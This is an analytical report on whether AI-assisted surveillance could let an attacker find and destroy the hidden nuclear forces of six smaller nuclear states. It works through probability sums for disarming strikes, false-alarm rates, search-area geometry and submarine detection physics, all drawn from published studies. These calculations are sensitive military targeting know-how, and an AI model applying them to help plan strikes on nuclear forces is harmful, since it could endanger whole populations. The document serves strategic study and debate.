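# The survivability of small and regional nuclear forces against AI-enabled targeting

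## Six small nuclear forces and how they hide

Nine states have nuclear weapons. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), the annual count for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that the United States and Russia own about 83 per cent of the warheads available for military use. China has roughly 620. The other six states (Britain, France, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel) have about 1,025 between them, and France has the most of the six, with about 290.

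Each of the six depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. The threat of retaliation gives an opponent a strong reason not to attack, unless the opponent expects to destroy every weapon on the first day. A large power can rely partly on numbers to ensure that some weapons survive. The United States keeps 400 long-range missiles in underground silos at known positions, and an attacker would have to hit all of them and find the submarines as well. A state with far fewer weapons mostly has to hide them under the sea, on roads and in forests, or in tunnels.

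Counterforce means attacking an opponent's nuclear weapons and their command system, not its cities. A disarming strike is a counterforce attack that aims to leave the victim unable to retaliate. An attacker seeking only damage limitation accepts some retaliation and tries to reduce it. Destroying 55 of North Korea's estimated 60 warheads would succeed as damage limitation but fail as a disarming strike, because the remaining five could still hit Seoul.

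The worry about artificial intelligence is that nuclear forces will no longer be able to hide. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) collects several versions of it. A committee of Britain's House of Lords accepted in 2023 that AI could threaten second-strike forces. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing wrote that China and Russia increasingly fear for their mobile missile launchers once tracking technology matures. A 2024 paper from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, argued that AI and better sensors endanger American missile submarines, and proposed mobile land-based missiles as a remedy. All three claims are forecasts, and the last two are in tension, since the American remedy for findable submarines is the kind of weapon that the Tsinghua researchers expect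 to become findable.

Kristensen and Korda assume that AI in nuclear command systems has so far done mostly support work, such as maintenance and training. AI in the opponent's surveillance and strike forces, many of which are conventional, matters more to a force that hides.

### The six forces

The warhead and launcher figures below are Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026. The last column gives the little that each government has stated. The choice of likely attacker is a judgement. Distances are rounded straight lines between capitals, so a launcher near a border may be much closer to the attacker. A missile submarine (SSBN) is a nuclear-powered submarine that carries nuclear-armed ballistic missiles. Israel's submarines are diesel-electric, so they are not SSBNs.

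| Force | Warheads (estimated) | Launchers or boats (estimated) | Usual way of hiding | Likely attacker and distance | Officially stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 225, of which 120 operationally available | 4 missile submarines, with 48 missiles for the 3 in service | One submarine always at sea | Russia, 2,500 km | Ceiling of 260 warheads; at least one boat always on patrol; no stockpile figures, under a policy announced in 2021 |
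| France | 290 | 4 missile submarines, with 48 missiles for the 3 in service; about 50 aircraft | Submarines at sea; aircraft rely on bases | Russia, 2,500 km | "Under 300" warheads (2020); an increase to come, and no further figures (2026) |
| India | 190 | 88 land-based launchers; 48 aircraft; 3 missile submarines | Mobile launchers; most warheads in separate storage; occasional submarine patrols | Pakistan, 700 km; China, 3,800 km | No first use; no stockpile figure |
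| Pakistan | 170 | 126 land-based launchers; 36 aircraft | Mobile launchers; warheads in separate storage | India, 700 km | No stockpile figure |
| North Korea | 60 | More than 150 older short- and medium-range launchers; newer types uncounted | Mobile launchers and tunnels | South Korea and the United States, 200 km from Seoul | A goal of "exponential" growth; no stockpile figure |
| Israel | 90 | 50 land-based missiles; about 50 aircraft; 5 submarines with up to 20 cruise missiles | Secrecy; warheads in separate storage; submarines | Iran, 1,600 km | Nothing: Israel neither confirms nor denies having the weapons |

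France has about 50 warheads for cruise missiles carried by Rafale aircraft, although it is often classed with Britain as a submarine power. Iran has no nuclear weapons, so an Iranian attack on Israel's nuclear force would have to be conventional. India faces two opponents, China and Pakistan, at very different ranges. In *Navigating the New Nuclear Map*, Sukin and Mukherjee summarise an argument that competition with the United States drives China's build-up, which prompts India to strengthen its second strike, which in turn makes Pakistan less secure.

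The Arms Control Association's *India Commissions Third Ballistic Missile Submarine* (2026) cites Indian media reports that the third boat entered service in April 2026, though the government has not officially announced it. The article calls three operational boats a crucial threshold for India. A navy needs at least three to keep one on patrol, since one may be in maintenance while another is in transit or training. India does not seem to be keeping one on patrol yet. Kristensen and Korda think it may occasionally send out a single boat with about 12 warheads, but they attach considerable uncertainty even to that.

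Agreement among published estimates is weaker evidence than it looks. The Week's *How big is India's nuclear arsenal* (2026) cites the Federation of American Scientists' estimate of about 190 Indian warheads, the same as SIPRI's. But Hans Kristensen worked on both, so they are effectively a single estimate.

North Korea gets more independent attention, but estimates of its arsenal vary widely. The Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update, August 26, 2026* (2026) records that US President Donald Trump put the arsenal at 57 warheads in August 2026. The Asia Business Daily's *First U.S. President to Publicly Address Issue... Possibility of Including Tactical Nukes* (2026) found that figure broadly in line with SIPRI's 60 and an older estimate of about 50. But Jung (2025), in *North Korea may already possess 150 nuclear warheads*, reported a think tank's estimate of up to 150,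 based on production rates and new facilities. Part of the spread may come from the difference between bomb material and finished bombs, since Kristensen and Korda themselves think North Korea has material for at least 90. The gap matters to an attacker because a strike that destroyed 60 warheads would not disarm North Korea if it had 150.

Hiding launchers also does less to protect a force that stores its warheads separately. Pakistan keeps its warheads in depots away from the launchers, and Kristensen and Korda assume that Israel does the same. India has long done so too, although its recent practice of sealing missiles in canisters suggests that some warheads may now stay mounted. Until crews collect the warheads, a launcher hidden in a forest carries no nuclear weapon, and the depot is the better target. Relying on a depot creates a risk of common-mode failure, in which one cause, such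 as a shared base or a broken code, exposes many weapons together.

### Finding and hitting a mobile launcher

To destroy a hidden weapon, an attacker has to find it, identify it, track it, strike it and check the result, a sequence called the targeting cycle. A mobile launcher, or transporter-erector-launcher (TEL), is a vehicle that carries, raises and fires a missile. Its crew might, for example, drive it out of a garage at night and park in a wood 30 kilometres away.

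Finding it is a task for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR), the collection and reading of data on an opponent's forces. Satellites photograph the region by camera or radar, drones watch stretches of road, and receivers pick up radio traffic. Machine learning, meaning software that learns patterns from examples, helps most with reading the data. It can mark every long vehicle in images of a whole province far faster than human analysts could. It can also cue sensors, for example by directing the next radar satellite to image the wood after a burst of radio traffic there. Su and colleagues describe sifting large volumes of data as AI's main contribution to detection and tracking. But the software can only read data that sensors have collected. A satellite in low orbit passes over the wood in a few minutes, and a drone can stay longer only if it survives the country's air defences.

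Next, the attacker has to tell whether the long vehicle is a launcher or a timber lorry. This is hard because launchers are rare. Suppose a country has 50 launchers and 100,000 heavy lorries, and a program recognises every launcher but also mistakes one lorry in a thousand for a launcher. It will label 150 vehicles as launchers, and 100 of them will be lorries. Combining different kinds of data reduces these false alarms, because few lorries share both a launcher's radar outline and its pattern of radio use. But a good decoy might share both, and its builders can test it on similar software.

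The launcher then moves again. Between sightings, software can predict where it is likely to go using years of recorded exercises, which show the garages crews use, how far they drive in a night, and which bridges can bear the weight. How well this would work in a war is unclear, because crews who fear for their lives may not drive as they did in training, and there are hardly any wartime examples to learn from. Su and colleagues report a similar concern about AI that would advise leaders in a nuclear crisis, because there are too few past cases to train it on. A prediction also only narrows the search, so the attacker still needs a sensor on the vehicle when the weapon arrives.

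The weapon's flight time depends mostly on distance. A cruise missile flying at 900 km/h needs about 47 minutes to cover 700 km, roughly the distance from New Delhi to Islamabad. In that time a launcher driving at 40 km/h can get 31 km away. If the attacker loses sight of it at the moment of firing, the launcher could be anywhere in a circle of about 3,000 square kilometres (less in practice, since launchers keep mostly to roads and firm ground). From 200 km away, the flight takes 13 minutes and the circle shrinks to about 250 square kilometres. A faster missile shrinks it further. Machine learning can help in the last seconds, when a seeker in the missile's nose matches its own image against stored images of the target, but it can't reduce the distance the missile has to fly.

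A case from May 2025 shows how easily people confuse finding a target with hitting it. India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at Pakistan, and according to Su and colleagues these had AI-based guidance and target recognition. One strike targeted Nur Khan air base, near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, cites India's attack when warning that autonomous weapons with AI-enabled targeting could hit nuclear-related infrastructure and provoke nuclear retaliation. The warning about escalation is fair, but the strike provides almost no evidence about how well nuclear forces can hide, because India already knew where the air base was and only needed good guidance to hit it.

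After a strike, the attacker has to use its sensors again to check the result. Software can compare images from before and after and flag a burnt-out vehicle, but the images will not show whether the vehicle was a decoy or whether its missile carried a warhead. The attacker then has to use another weapon or accept the uncertainty, and in a disarming strike that uncertainty applies to every launcher on the target list.

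### What sets small forces apart

All nuclear powers face some version of this problem. It is worse for small ones because they have few targets to protect, are often close to the attacker, and have little money to replace whatever can no longer be hidden.

The United States has 14 missile submarines, 400 silo missiles and about 65 nuclear-capable bombers. Britain normally has one submarine at sea, carrying about 40 warheads. An opponent of Britain can use its best ships, aircraft and analysts to hunt that one submarine for months, and needs to succeed only once. An opponent of the United States would have to destroy many targets on the same day, across three kinds of weapon.

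A weapon fired from farther away takes longer to arrive, and the area of the circle in the launcher example grows with the square of that flight time. Distance also determines how long the victim has to think. Su and colleagues recount that an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming BrahMos carried a nuclear warhead.

The projected cost of America's next land-based missile, the Sentinel, has risen by about 81 per cent, but Washington is still buying it, along with at least 12 new submarines and 100 bombers. If one type of weapon became easy to find, the United States would rely on the others while engineers worked on a fix. Britain has no nuclear force other than its submarines. It began building their replacements in 2016 and expects the first to enter service in the early 2030s. A detection method that matured in five years would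 develop much faster than Britain can replace its submarines.

The six do not share these handicaps equally. Britain and France are rich and far from Russia, but they have few submarines. Pakistan has 162 launchers and aircraft, a comparatively long target list, but India is next door. North Korea is probably the worst off in both distance and money. France has announced an increase in its arsenal, Britain has raised its warhead ceiling, and the Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons and Missile Programs* quotes a 2026 American intelligence assessment that North Korea is "committed to expanding" its missile and warhead programmes. More warheads help only if they come with more places to hide, because adding warheads to the same submarine gives the attacker nothing extra to find.

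### What would count as failure

An attack can defeat a small nuclear force by leaving it with no usable warhead or nobody able to order a launch, or by leaving it with too few weapons to deter. Surviving warheads are those still usable after the attack, and delivered warheads are those that crews then launch and that work and reach their targets. Malfunctions and missile defences can make the number delivered smaller than the number that survive. Supporters of minimum deterrence hold that a small number of deliverable warheads is enough, so an attacker would have to come very close to total success before deterrence failed. If deterrence instead requires the ability to destroy dozens of targets, a much less successful attack could defeat it.

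The threshold also depends on what the attacker believes. A government that wrongly believes its software has found every launcher may attack. Deterrence would then fail even though the hidden launchers survived and could retaliate.

The six forces would also fail in different ways. If an enemy destroyed Britain's other submarines in port, Britain would have about 40 warheads left if the patrolling submarine survived and none if it didn't. Pakistan's force would shrink launcher by launcher. If its 126 land-based launchers had dispersed with their warheads and India destroyed nine in ten, 12 or 13 would remain, and India would have to decide before attacking whether it could accept that many.

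## The arithmetic of destroying a small force

The 12 or 13 launchers Pakistan would keep after losing nine in ten are only an average. If an attacker has the same probability p of destroying each of N targets, and the outcomes are independent, each target survives with probability 1 − p and the expected number of survivors is N(1 − p). With 126 launchers and p = 0.9, that is 12.6.

For a disarming strike, the chance that nothing survives matters more than the average number of survivors. The attacker has to destroy all N targets, so if each is destroyed independently with probability p, the chance of total success is pᴺ.

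| Targets (N) | Expected survivors at p = 0.9 | Chance that none survives at p = 0.9 | p needed for a 90% chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 66% | 0.974 |
| 10 | 1 | 35% | 0.9895 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.5% | 0.998 |
| 126 | 12.6 | 1 in 580,000 | 0.9992 |

An attacker who wants a 90 per cent chance of destroying all 50 targets must have no more than about a one in 500 chance of missing each one. If p is the chance of destroying each target and N is the number of targets, the chance of destroying them all is pᴺ. When p is high, this is close to e⁻ˢ, where S is the expected number of survivors. An attacker who expects one survivor therefore has only a 35 to 37 per cent chance of destroying every target, and one who wants 90 per cent confidence must reduce the expected number of survivors to about 0.1.

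Loss (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?*, explains that planners would hold themselves to this standard because even one working warhead could do unacceptable damage. The standard is easier to meet against a small force. Oelrich (2001), in *Sizing Post-Cold War Nuclear Forces*, called counterforce "essentially hopeless" when Russia had thousands of weapons, but thought it might be less hopeless against much smaller arsenals.

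### Finding sets the ceiling

An attacker has to find a target before destroying it, so p is roughly the probability of finding it multiplied by the probability of destroying it once found. Extra weapons raise only the second probability. If the attacker finds 90 per cent of the launchers, p can't rise above 0.9 however many missiles it fires at them. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* describes mobile launchers as extremely difficult to locate for long enough to strike, but easy to destroy with accurate and current position data.

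Silos are the opposite case, because the attacker knows where they are. The American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press use them to make the best-known argument that p is rising, which they summarise in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017). They estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90 per cent chance now. Firing one such warhead at each of 200 silos would leave about 20 standing. If warheads fail independently, firing two at each silo would leave two standing on average, with a 13 per cent chance of leaving none, and firing three would raise that chance to 82 per cent. Accuracy also makes it practical to fire several warheads at one silo. Ludvik (2017) explains in *Article Review 88* that a warhead that misses can explode and wreck the next one on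 its way in, but accurate warheads hardly ever miss.

None of this helps much against a mobile launcher hidden in woodland. Lieber and Press accept that finding mobile forces remains a major challenge, but argue that better radar satellites, drones, ground sensors and data processing are reducing the protection that mobility gives. The main dispute is over how much they have reduced it, and much of that dispute concerns false alarms.

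In 2001, analysts at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, analysed how radar that detects moving vehicles could be used to hunt for Chinese launchers. They assumed that software would recognise 80 per cent of moving launchers but mistake 20 per cent of moving lorries and 5 per cent of moving cars for launchers. They also assumed only a tenth of the launchers would be moving at any moment. Applied to 100 launchers and China's vehicle numbers for 2018, these assumptions give about 180,000 false alarms for every launcher correctly identified.

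Pakistan is a much easier case for an attacker. In 2015 it had about 2.7 million cars and 500,000 lorries and buses. On RAND's assumptions, about 208,000 of these would be moving in rural areas at any moment. The software would flag about 25,000 of them, along with 10 of Pakistan's 126 launchers. But if the error rate fell to one vehicle in 10,000, there would be only about 21 false alarms, and an attacker could check or bomb all 31 flagged vehicles. Better recognition software could therefore make a hopeless search feasible in a country of Pakistan's size. Crews would try to raise the error rate again, for instance by disguising a launcher as a crane or a box lorry.

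Even then, the attacker would have found only 10 launchers. About 113 more would be parked, and the attacker would need other sensors to find them because radar that detects movement would miss them. Loss concluded that image recognition would improve the hunt for launchers only marginally, not enough to give leaders certainty. Recognition software has improved a great deal since 2019, but it still depends on the sensors.

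### Hiding places and warheads

In the formula, N is the number of separate targets the attacker has to destroy, which may be far smaller than the number of warheads. If one submarine carries 40 warheads and has a 95 per cent chance of surviving, 38 warheads survive on average, but there is a 5 per cent chance that none do. If the 40 warheads are spread over 40 launchers, each with a 50 per cent chance of surviving, the average falls to 20, but the chance of losing them all is about one in a trillion, and the chance that fewer than ten survive is about one in 3,000.

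Extra warheads on the same submarine would not lower its 5 per cent risk, but if a second submarine were at sea, equally hard to find and sharing no vulnerabilities with the first, the risk of losing both would be 0.25 per cent.

This also qualifies Lieber and Press's warning that arms control agreements which cut only nuclear weapons leave an attacker with fewer targets. That is true if a state scraps launchers or boats, but if Britain took ten warheads off its patrolling submarine, an attacker would still have one submarine to find.

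If warheads are stored separately from their launchers, the attacker may have fewer targets to destroy than the number of launchers suggests. Suppose the 40 launchers draw their warheads from four depots, and the attack comes before the crews have collected them. N is then four. With a 50 per cent chance of destroying each depot, the attacker has a 6 per cent chance of destroying every warhead, which is slightly worse for the defender than the single submarine. Depots don't move, so 90 per cent may be more realistic if the attacker has identified them, which raises the chance of total loss to 66 per cent. Dispersing the warheads in a crisis raises N from four to 40, provided the order comes in time.

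### When launchers share a weakness

The one-in-a-trillion figure depends on each launcher's survival being independent of the others'. Real launchers are not independent, because they come from the same factory, their crews learn from the same manual, and they receive orders over the same network.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a single intelligence breakthrough reveals every launcher, and that the attacker destroys whatever it finds. The chance of total loss is then at least 10 per cent, whatever the odds without a breakthrough. Expected survivors fall only from 20 to 18, so the average hardly reflects this risk. Building 40 more launchers would not bring the risk below 10 per cent, because the same breakthrough would reveal those too. Such a common-mode failure can defeat a force that looks safe when each launcher is assessed separately. The 10 per cent is only an illustration,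 but any plausible figure is far larger than one in a trillion.

Such shared weaknesses can greatly increase an attacker's chance of destroying the whole force, even if its average chance of destroying each launcher stays the same. With 50 launchers and an average p of 0.9, the chance of destroying all of them is 0.5 per cent if their fates are independent, but 90 per cent if they all survive or are all destroyed together.

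Cold War submarines provide a precedent. According to Lieber and Press, the United States at times trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. Soviet boats of the time were noisy, so a navy that had learned to follow one could follow others.

AI may well help an attacker who has found one launcher find others. Unlike a human analyst, software that learns what gives a launcher away, such as the heat of its generator or the way its escort vehicles park, can check every image of the country for the same signs that night. Bracken (2020), in *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, expects progress to come from combining drone video, phone tracking, security cameras and hacked computers, with AI directing the sensors and extracting targets from the data. He doubts that any one technology, such as a better satellite, would be enough. His broader view of AI's role partly explains why he is more worried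 than Loss, who uses "AI" to mean only the recognition of objects in images.

Bracken also worries that an insider or a cyber attack could cripple a whole mobile force without locating any launchers, by disrupting its command system or interfering with the locks on its warheads. He points to reports that an insider planted Stuxnet, the computer virus that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. If 40 launchers share one network, a single attack of this kind could disable most or all of them.

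Shared causes can also work against the attacker. If crews change their camouflage and the software no longer recognises it, the attacker may miss every launcher at once. An attacker who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of that can't have more than 90 per cent confidence in total success, however well the software did in peacetime.

### How the search area grows

A target moving at speed v could be anywhere within a circle of radius vt around its last known position, where t is the time since the attacker lost contact. The area of that circle is πv²t².

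After an hour at 40 km/h, a launcher could be anywhere in about 5,000 square kilometres. A submarine at 5 knots (about 9 km/h) is much slower, but a navy may lose track of it for much longer. After a day, it could be anywhere in about 155,000 square kilometres, an area larger than England.

To hit a mobile launcher, the attacker has to narrow the search back down to a very small area. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, estimated that an experienced F-15E crew would have a "pretty good chance" of finding a launcher within two square kilometres. A launcher driving at 40 km/h could be anywhere in an area that size 72 seconds after it was last located. Seekers and drones have improved since then, so attackers can probably search a larger area now, but each extra minute of driving still makes the launcher harder to find.

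A search that starts too late can never catch up. Suppose the attacker starts looking t₀ hours after losing contact and sweeps outward. To catch up with the growing circle, it must search at least 4πv²t₀ square kilometres an hour, even if the target never doubles back into ground already covered. For the launcher, this minimum is about 20,000 square kilometres an hour after a one-hour delay, but only 2,000 after a six-minute delay. AI could therefore make a large difference without any better sensor, by cutting the time between the picture and the next search order.

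The same geometry limits the attacker's aircraft. RAND's analysts considered a launcher that stays put for four minutes after a patrolling aircraft learns where it is. At about 80 per cent of the speed of sound, the aircraft can fly nearly 60 kilometres in that time, so it can guard a circle of about 11,000 square kilometres. Covering North Korea would take about 11 aircraft on constant patrol, and covering Pakistan would take about 80. Keeping one aircraft on patrol may take four in all, which raises the totals to 44 and 320. They would all have to patrol where air defences could not shoot them down.

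The circles are upper limits on the area an attacker must search, and geography often reduces that area. If there is half a kilometre of suitable road for every square kilometre of land, and a launcher can park up to 100 metres from the road on either side, the search area falls from 5,000 square kilometres to about 500. In a mountain valley with a single road, the attacker has 80 kilometres of road to search after an hour, and that length grows in proportion to time, while the area of a circle grows with the square of time.

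A straight coast halves the area where a submarine could be. In a channel 50 kilometres wide, that area after a day is about 22,000 square kilometres instead of 155,000. A navy may do better to wait at the channel's exits than to search it.

The formula doesn't apply to launchers in tunnels. A launcher inside a tunnel may not be moving, but the attacker can't tell from above whether the tunnel is occupied. Instead of searching an area, the attacker can watch the tunnel's entrances or try to collapse them. If it knows every entrance, the tunnel is a fixed, hardened target, and the argument about accurate weapons applies to it as well. Otherwise, the launcher can leave unseen through an entrance the attacker doesn't know about.

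Analysts dispute how far such results carry over from one country to another. Lieber and Press mapped how well sensors could cover North Korea's roads, but Ludvik points to their footnote conceding that the results do not apply directly to much bigger countries such as Russia and China. He thinks readers may overestimate how exposed mobile launchers are. Of the six small forces, India's has by far the most land to disperse over, so the caveat applies more to India than to North Korea.

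### An attacker who does not know N

These sums hold only if the attacker knows how many targets there are. It can't deliberately destroy a launcher that is missing from its target list. The chance of total success is therefore the chance that the list is complete multiplied by pᴺ. An attacker that is 80 per cent sure its list is complete can't be more than 80 per cent sure of a disarming strike, even with perfect weapons.

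Target lists have been badly wrong before, even for fixed sites. American targeters knew of only eight nuclear-related facilities in Iraq when the fighting stopped in 1991, and United Nations inspectors identified 21 just after the war.

North Korea's long-range missiles present the same difficulty today. 38 North's *Does North Korea Really Have So Few ICBMs?* (2025) contrasts an American intelligence estimate of "10 or fewer" deployed intercontinental missiles with the 16 ICBM-size launchers seen at one parade. Another 19 were apparently under construction in 2024. A launcher on parade need not have a deployed missile, and American intelligence may have better evidence than it has published. But if an attacker planned for ten and there were 16, a perfect strike would leave six. 38 North's *Is North Korea Pursuing a “Juche-Oriented” Nuclear Triad?* (2026) puts the shorter-range force at over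 200 launchers for missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. An attacker who can't tell which of them have nuclear warheads has to target them all.

The attacker may not know afterwards how many launchers it has destroyed. Loss recounts that coalition aircraft flew about 1,500 strikes against Iraq's mobile Scud missiles in 1991, and their crews reported destroying about 80 launchers. In its own survey, the US Air Force could not confirm that they had destroyed any. Most of what they hit seems to have been decoys, tanker lorries and other vehicles.

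## Can AI find a missile submarine in the open Atlantic?

A disarming strike on Britain would depend on finding and sinking the one missile submarine it usually has at sea. The published evidence is mostly against the prediction that AI will make this likely by creating a "transparent ocean", in which submarines would be about as easy to see as ships. AI makes sonar data easier to interpret, but getting a usable signal from a quiet submarine in a huge ocean, and then keeping it, is harder than interpreting the data.

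### From a faint sound to an attack

Anti-submarine warfare (ASW) means finding, following and attacking submarines. It relies mainly on sound, because light and radio waves fade quickly in seawater. A submarine's pumps, turbines and propeller make noise that other vessels can pick up with underwater microphones (passive sonar). Those vessels can also send out a pulse of sound and listen for the echo (active sonar), which works even on a silent submarine. But the submarine's crew can generally hear the pulse from much farther away than the sender can detect the submarine, which gives them a chance to avoid detection (Stefanick, 2025, *Undersea nuclear forces*).

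Software then has to separate the submarine's noise from that of waves, shipping and whales, and machine learning helps most clearly at this step. *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez, 2026) examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. It found that only AI applied to passive sonar could improve detection, and called the improvement evolutionary.

Improving software's sensitivity increases detection range by a smaller factor, because the intensity of a sound in open water falls roughly with the square of distance. Software that could recognise a signal four times weaker would double the range. Changes in background noise can easily cancel that gain. Stefanick reports that noise in the deep South China Sea can differ by a factor of 100 between winter and summer, which by the same rule would change the range tenfold. He also found that published neural networks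 still did worse as the signal became weaker relative to the noise. Newer models may do better, but software cannot detect a submarine if its sound does not reach the microphone.

Machine learning is well suited to classification, or deciding whether a noise comes from a submarine or a trawler. In the House of Commons Defence Committee's *One-off Session on Undersea Activity* (2026), John Aitken, a retired commodore and former deputy director of submarines in the Royal Navy, said software could label everything it recognises, such as merchant ships, and leave the operator to examine the rest. That would suit an attacker with few recordings of British submarines to train the software on.

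The attacker still needs to work out the submarine's position. A single passive sonar gives the direction of a sound but little information about its distance, so the searching vessel has to manoeuvre for a second bearing or compare bearings with other sensors. Software can do the comparison, provided the sensors can communicate, which is difficult under water. The attacker then has to repeat this process for hours or weeks to keep track of the submarine.

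Sinking a missile submarine is easier than finding one. AI Frontiers describes submarines as extremely stealthy but vulnerable once detected, and at 5 knots a submarine travels less than 5 kilometres in half an hour. But Peter Roberts, a defence researcher at the University of Exeter, warned the committee that a submarine found now might well be gone an hour later, so the weapon has to be close or fast.

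### The case for a transparent ocean

David Stupples, a professor of electronic engineering at City St George's, University of London, made the optimistic case in 2025 for detecting submarines by combining many weak sources of data. Radar satellites would look for ripples and temperature differences at the surface, magnetometers would measure how a steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and internet cables on the seabed would double as microphones. Hundreds of uncrewed boats would carry more sensors. AI would merge the data around the clock and learn how submarines behave in order to forecast their movements. Several odd readings in the same place could amount to a confident detection, even if each meant little alone. Stupples thinks that by the 2030s the oceans may become as transparent as radar made the skies, though he accepts that this is still technically ambitious.

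Similar forecasts go back at least a decade. Breaking Defense's *Transparent Sea* (2015) reported a study by Bryan Clark, a former American submariner, who argued that new sensors and "big data" were making submarines much easier to detect. In *Will Trident Still Work in the Future?* (2016), BASIC, a think tank that favours nuclear disarmament, warned that Britain's missile submarines might stop working as a deterrent within 20 years. It expected swarms of underwater drones to follow the boats for months. *Transparent Oceans?* (2020), from the Australian National University, concluded that by the 2050s submarines might be unable to keep up with advances in detection. Clark has since written that new sonar alone will not make the oceans transparent. BASIC's forecast runs until 2036, so it could still come true.

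In June 2026 AI Frontiers published a more specific proposal. A large constellation of radar satellites would look for submarines' wakes, and other satellites would use lidar, which measures depth with laser pulses and can detect even a stationary submarine. AI would make the satellites cheap enough to build in large numbers. According to the article, lidar needs clear weather and the satellites would reveal a submarine only temporarily, so underwater drones would have to keep track of it.

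Each of these methods has physical limits. Radar detects a submarine's effect on the surface. Stefanick cites a Chinese simulation in which radar could detect a wake under suitable conditions, but the chance fell sharply if the submarine was slow or deep, or the wind was strong. Missile submarines patrol slowly and at depth, and the North Atlantic is windy.

Lidar can detect submarines only down to about 200 metres, according to AI Frontiers, and clouds block it. Stefanick puts cloud cover over the Taiwan Strait at 50 to nearly 80 per cent, and the North Atlantic is similarly cloudy. He calculates that a satellite moving at 7 kilometres a second would need to fire about 2,000 pulses a second to hit a hull 10 metres wide three times, which takes a laser of about 2 kilowatts.

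Such a beam covers a very narrow strip. Strips 100 metres apart would cross most boats unless they lay nearly parallel to the beam's path. At that spacing, one beam would need about 165 days above 10 million square kilometres of ocean to cover it once, so daily coverage would take 165 beams overhead at all times. Since that area is 2 per cent of the Earth's surface, the attacker would need roughly 8,000 single-beam satellites spread evenly around the globe. AI might well make the satellites cheaper, but the clouds and the depth limit would remain.

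Stupples says quantum magnetometers could, in theory, detect a submarine tens of kilometres away. Stefanick puts the range of existing methods at about one kilometre and mentions a claim of 6 kilometres for quantum instruments. A submarine's magnetic field weakens with the cube of distance, so extending the range from one kilometre to 10 requires an instrument 1,000 times more sensitive, and extending it to 30 requires one 27,000 times more sensitive. Such an instrument would also be easier to fool with decoys, which would need to imitate only a very weak field.

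A cable could detect submarines only near its route. If we assume a detection range of 10 kilometres on either side, a 6,000-kilometre cable would cover 120,000 square kilometres, or just over 1 per cent of the same patrol area. It might detect a submarine crossing it, but submarine crews can look up where the cables run.

### Ten million cells and one submarine

Combining data is the strongest part of Stupples's argument, and a worked example shows when it would succeed. Suppose a network of sensors watches 10 million square kilometres of the Atlantic, divided into cells of one square kilometre, and software checks each cell for a submarine every three hours. It raises a false alarm in one cell in 100,000, which is ten times better than the improved launcher-recognition software in the Pakistan example. On each pass, it would still report about 100 submarines that don't exist, or 800 a day.

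Aircraft could not realistically investigate every reported contact, because each would need its own search. If an aircraft takes three hours to arrive, a submarine moving at 5 knots could be anywhere within 28 kilometres of the reported position, an area of about 2,400 square kilometres.

But software can throw out most of the false contacts without sending anyone to investigate. A real submarine should produce a second contact within 28 kilometres of the first on the next pass, and a third within 28 kilometres of the second on the pass after. The last column of the table gives the number of such three-contact tracks that would appear by chance, assuming that false alarms are random.

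| False-alarm rate per cell | False contacts per pass | False contacts per day | False tracks over three passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 80,000 | about 59,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 8,000 | about 59 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 800 | about 0.06 |

At a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, false tracks almost disappear. At one in 1,000, they outnumber the false contacts on each pass, because every false contact has more than two others within reach on the next pass. The tipping point is about one in 2,400. Stefanick describes the same effect in real tracking systems, which can fail above a certain density of false alarms even with unlimited computing power. A moderate improvement in AI could matter a great deal if it brought a system's false-alarm rate below that point.

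The system also has to detect the submarine on every pass. If it detects the boat 90 per cent of the time, it will get three detections in a row 73 per cent of the time. At a 30 per cent detection rate, that falls to under 3 per cent. Operators can make the software more sensitive, but then it raises more false alarms. Requiring several kinds of sensor to agree also lowers the chance of finding the boat, because each of them has to detect it.

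An eddy or a shoal of fish can last for hours and drift, leaving a track much like a submarine's, so real false alarms aren't random. A decoy can leave a similar track, and Stefanick notes that a navy can make a decoy by playing a looped recording of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker.

### How long a search would take

Without such a network, Russia would have to send its own submarines to look. A standard formula gives a searcher's chance of finding a randomly moving target within time t as 1 − e^(−wvt/A), where w is the width of the strip the searcher covers, v is its speed and A is the search area. With n searchers, the exponent becomes −nwvt/A.

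Stefanick assumes that a hunting submarine can hear its target up to 10 kilometres away on either side and travels at 10 km/h. At that range and speed, ten American submarines looking for five Russian or Chinese boats in 3 million square kilometres would need about 180 days to have a 95 per cent chance of finding any given one. Roberts told the committee that Russia has 16 hunter-killer submarines. If all 16 searched 10 million square kilometres of the Atlantic, they would have a 37 per cent chance of finding one British boat in two months and would need about 13 months to have a 95 per cent chance.

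That figure is high because it assumes that every Russian hunter-killer is at sea with nothing else to do, that NATO leaves them all alone, and that they never waste time on a false contact. Ten kilometres is also a generous detection range. Stefanick cites a Chinese naval study that modelled the range at which an American towed sonar could hear a slow Chinese submarine in the Miyako Strait, near Okinawa, and estimated it at 1 to 6 kilometres. At 3 kilometres, Russia's chance of detection over two months drops to 13 per cent. If AI then doubled the range to 6 kilometres, the chance would nearly double, to 24 per cent.

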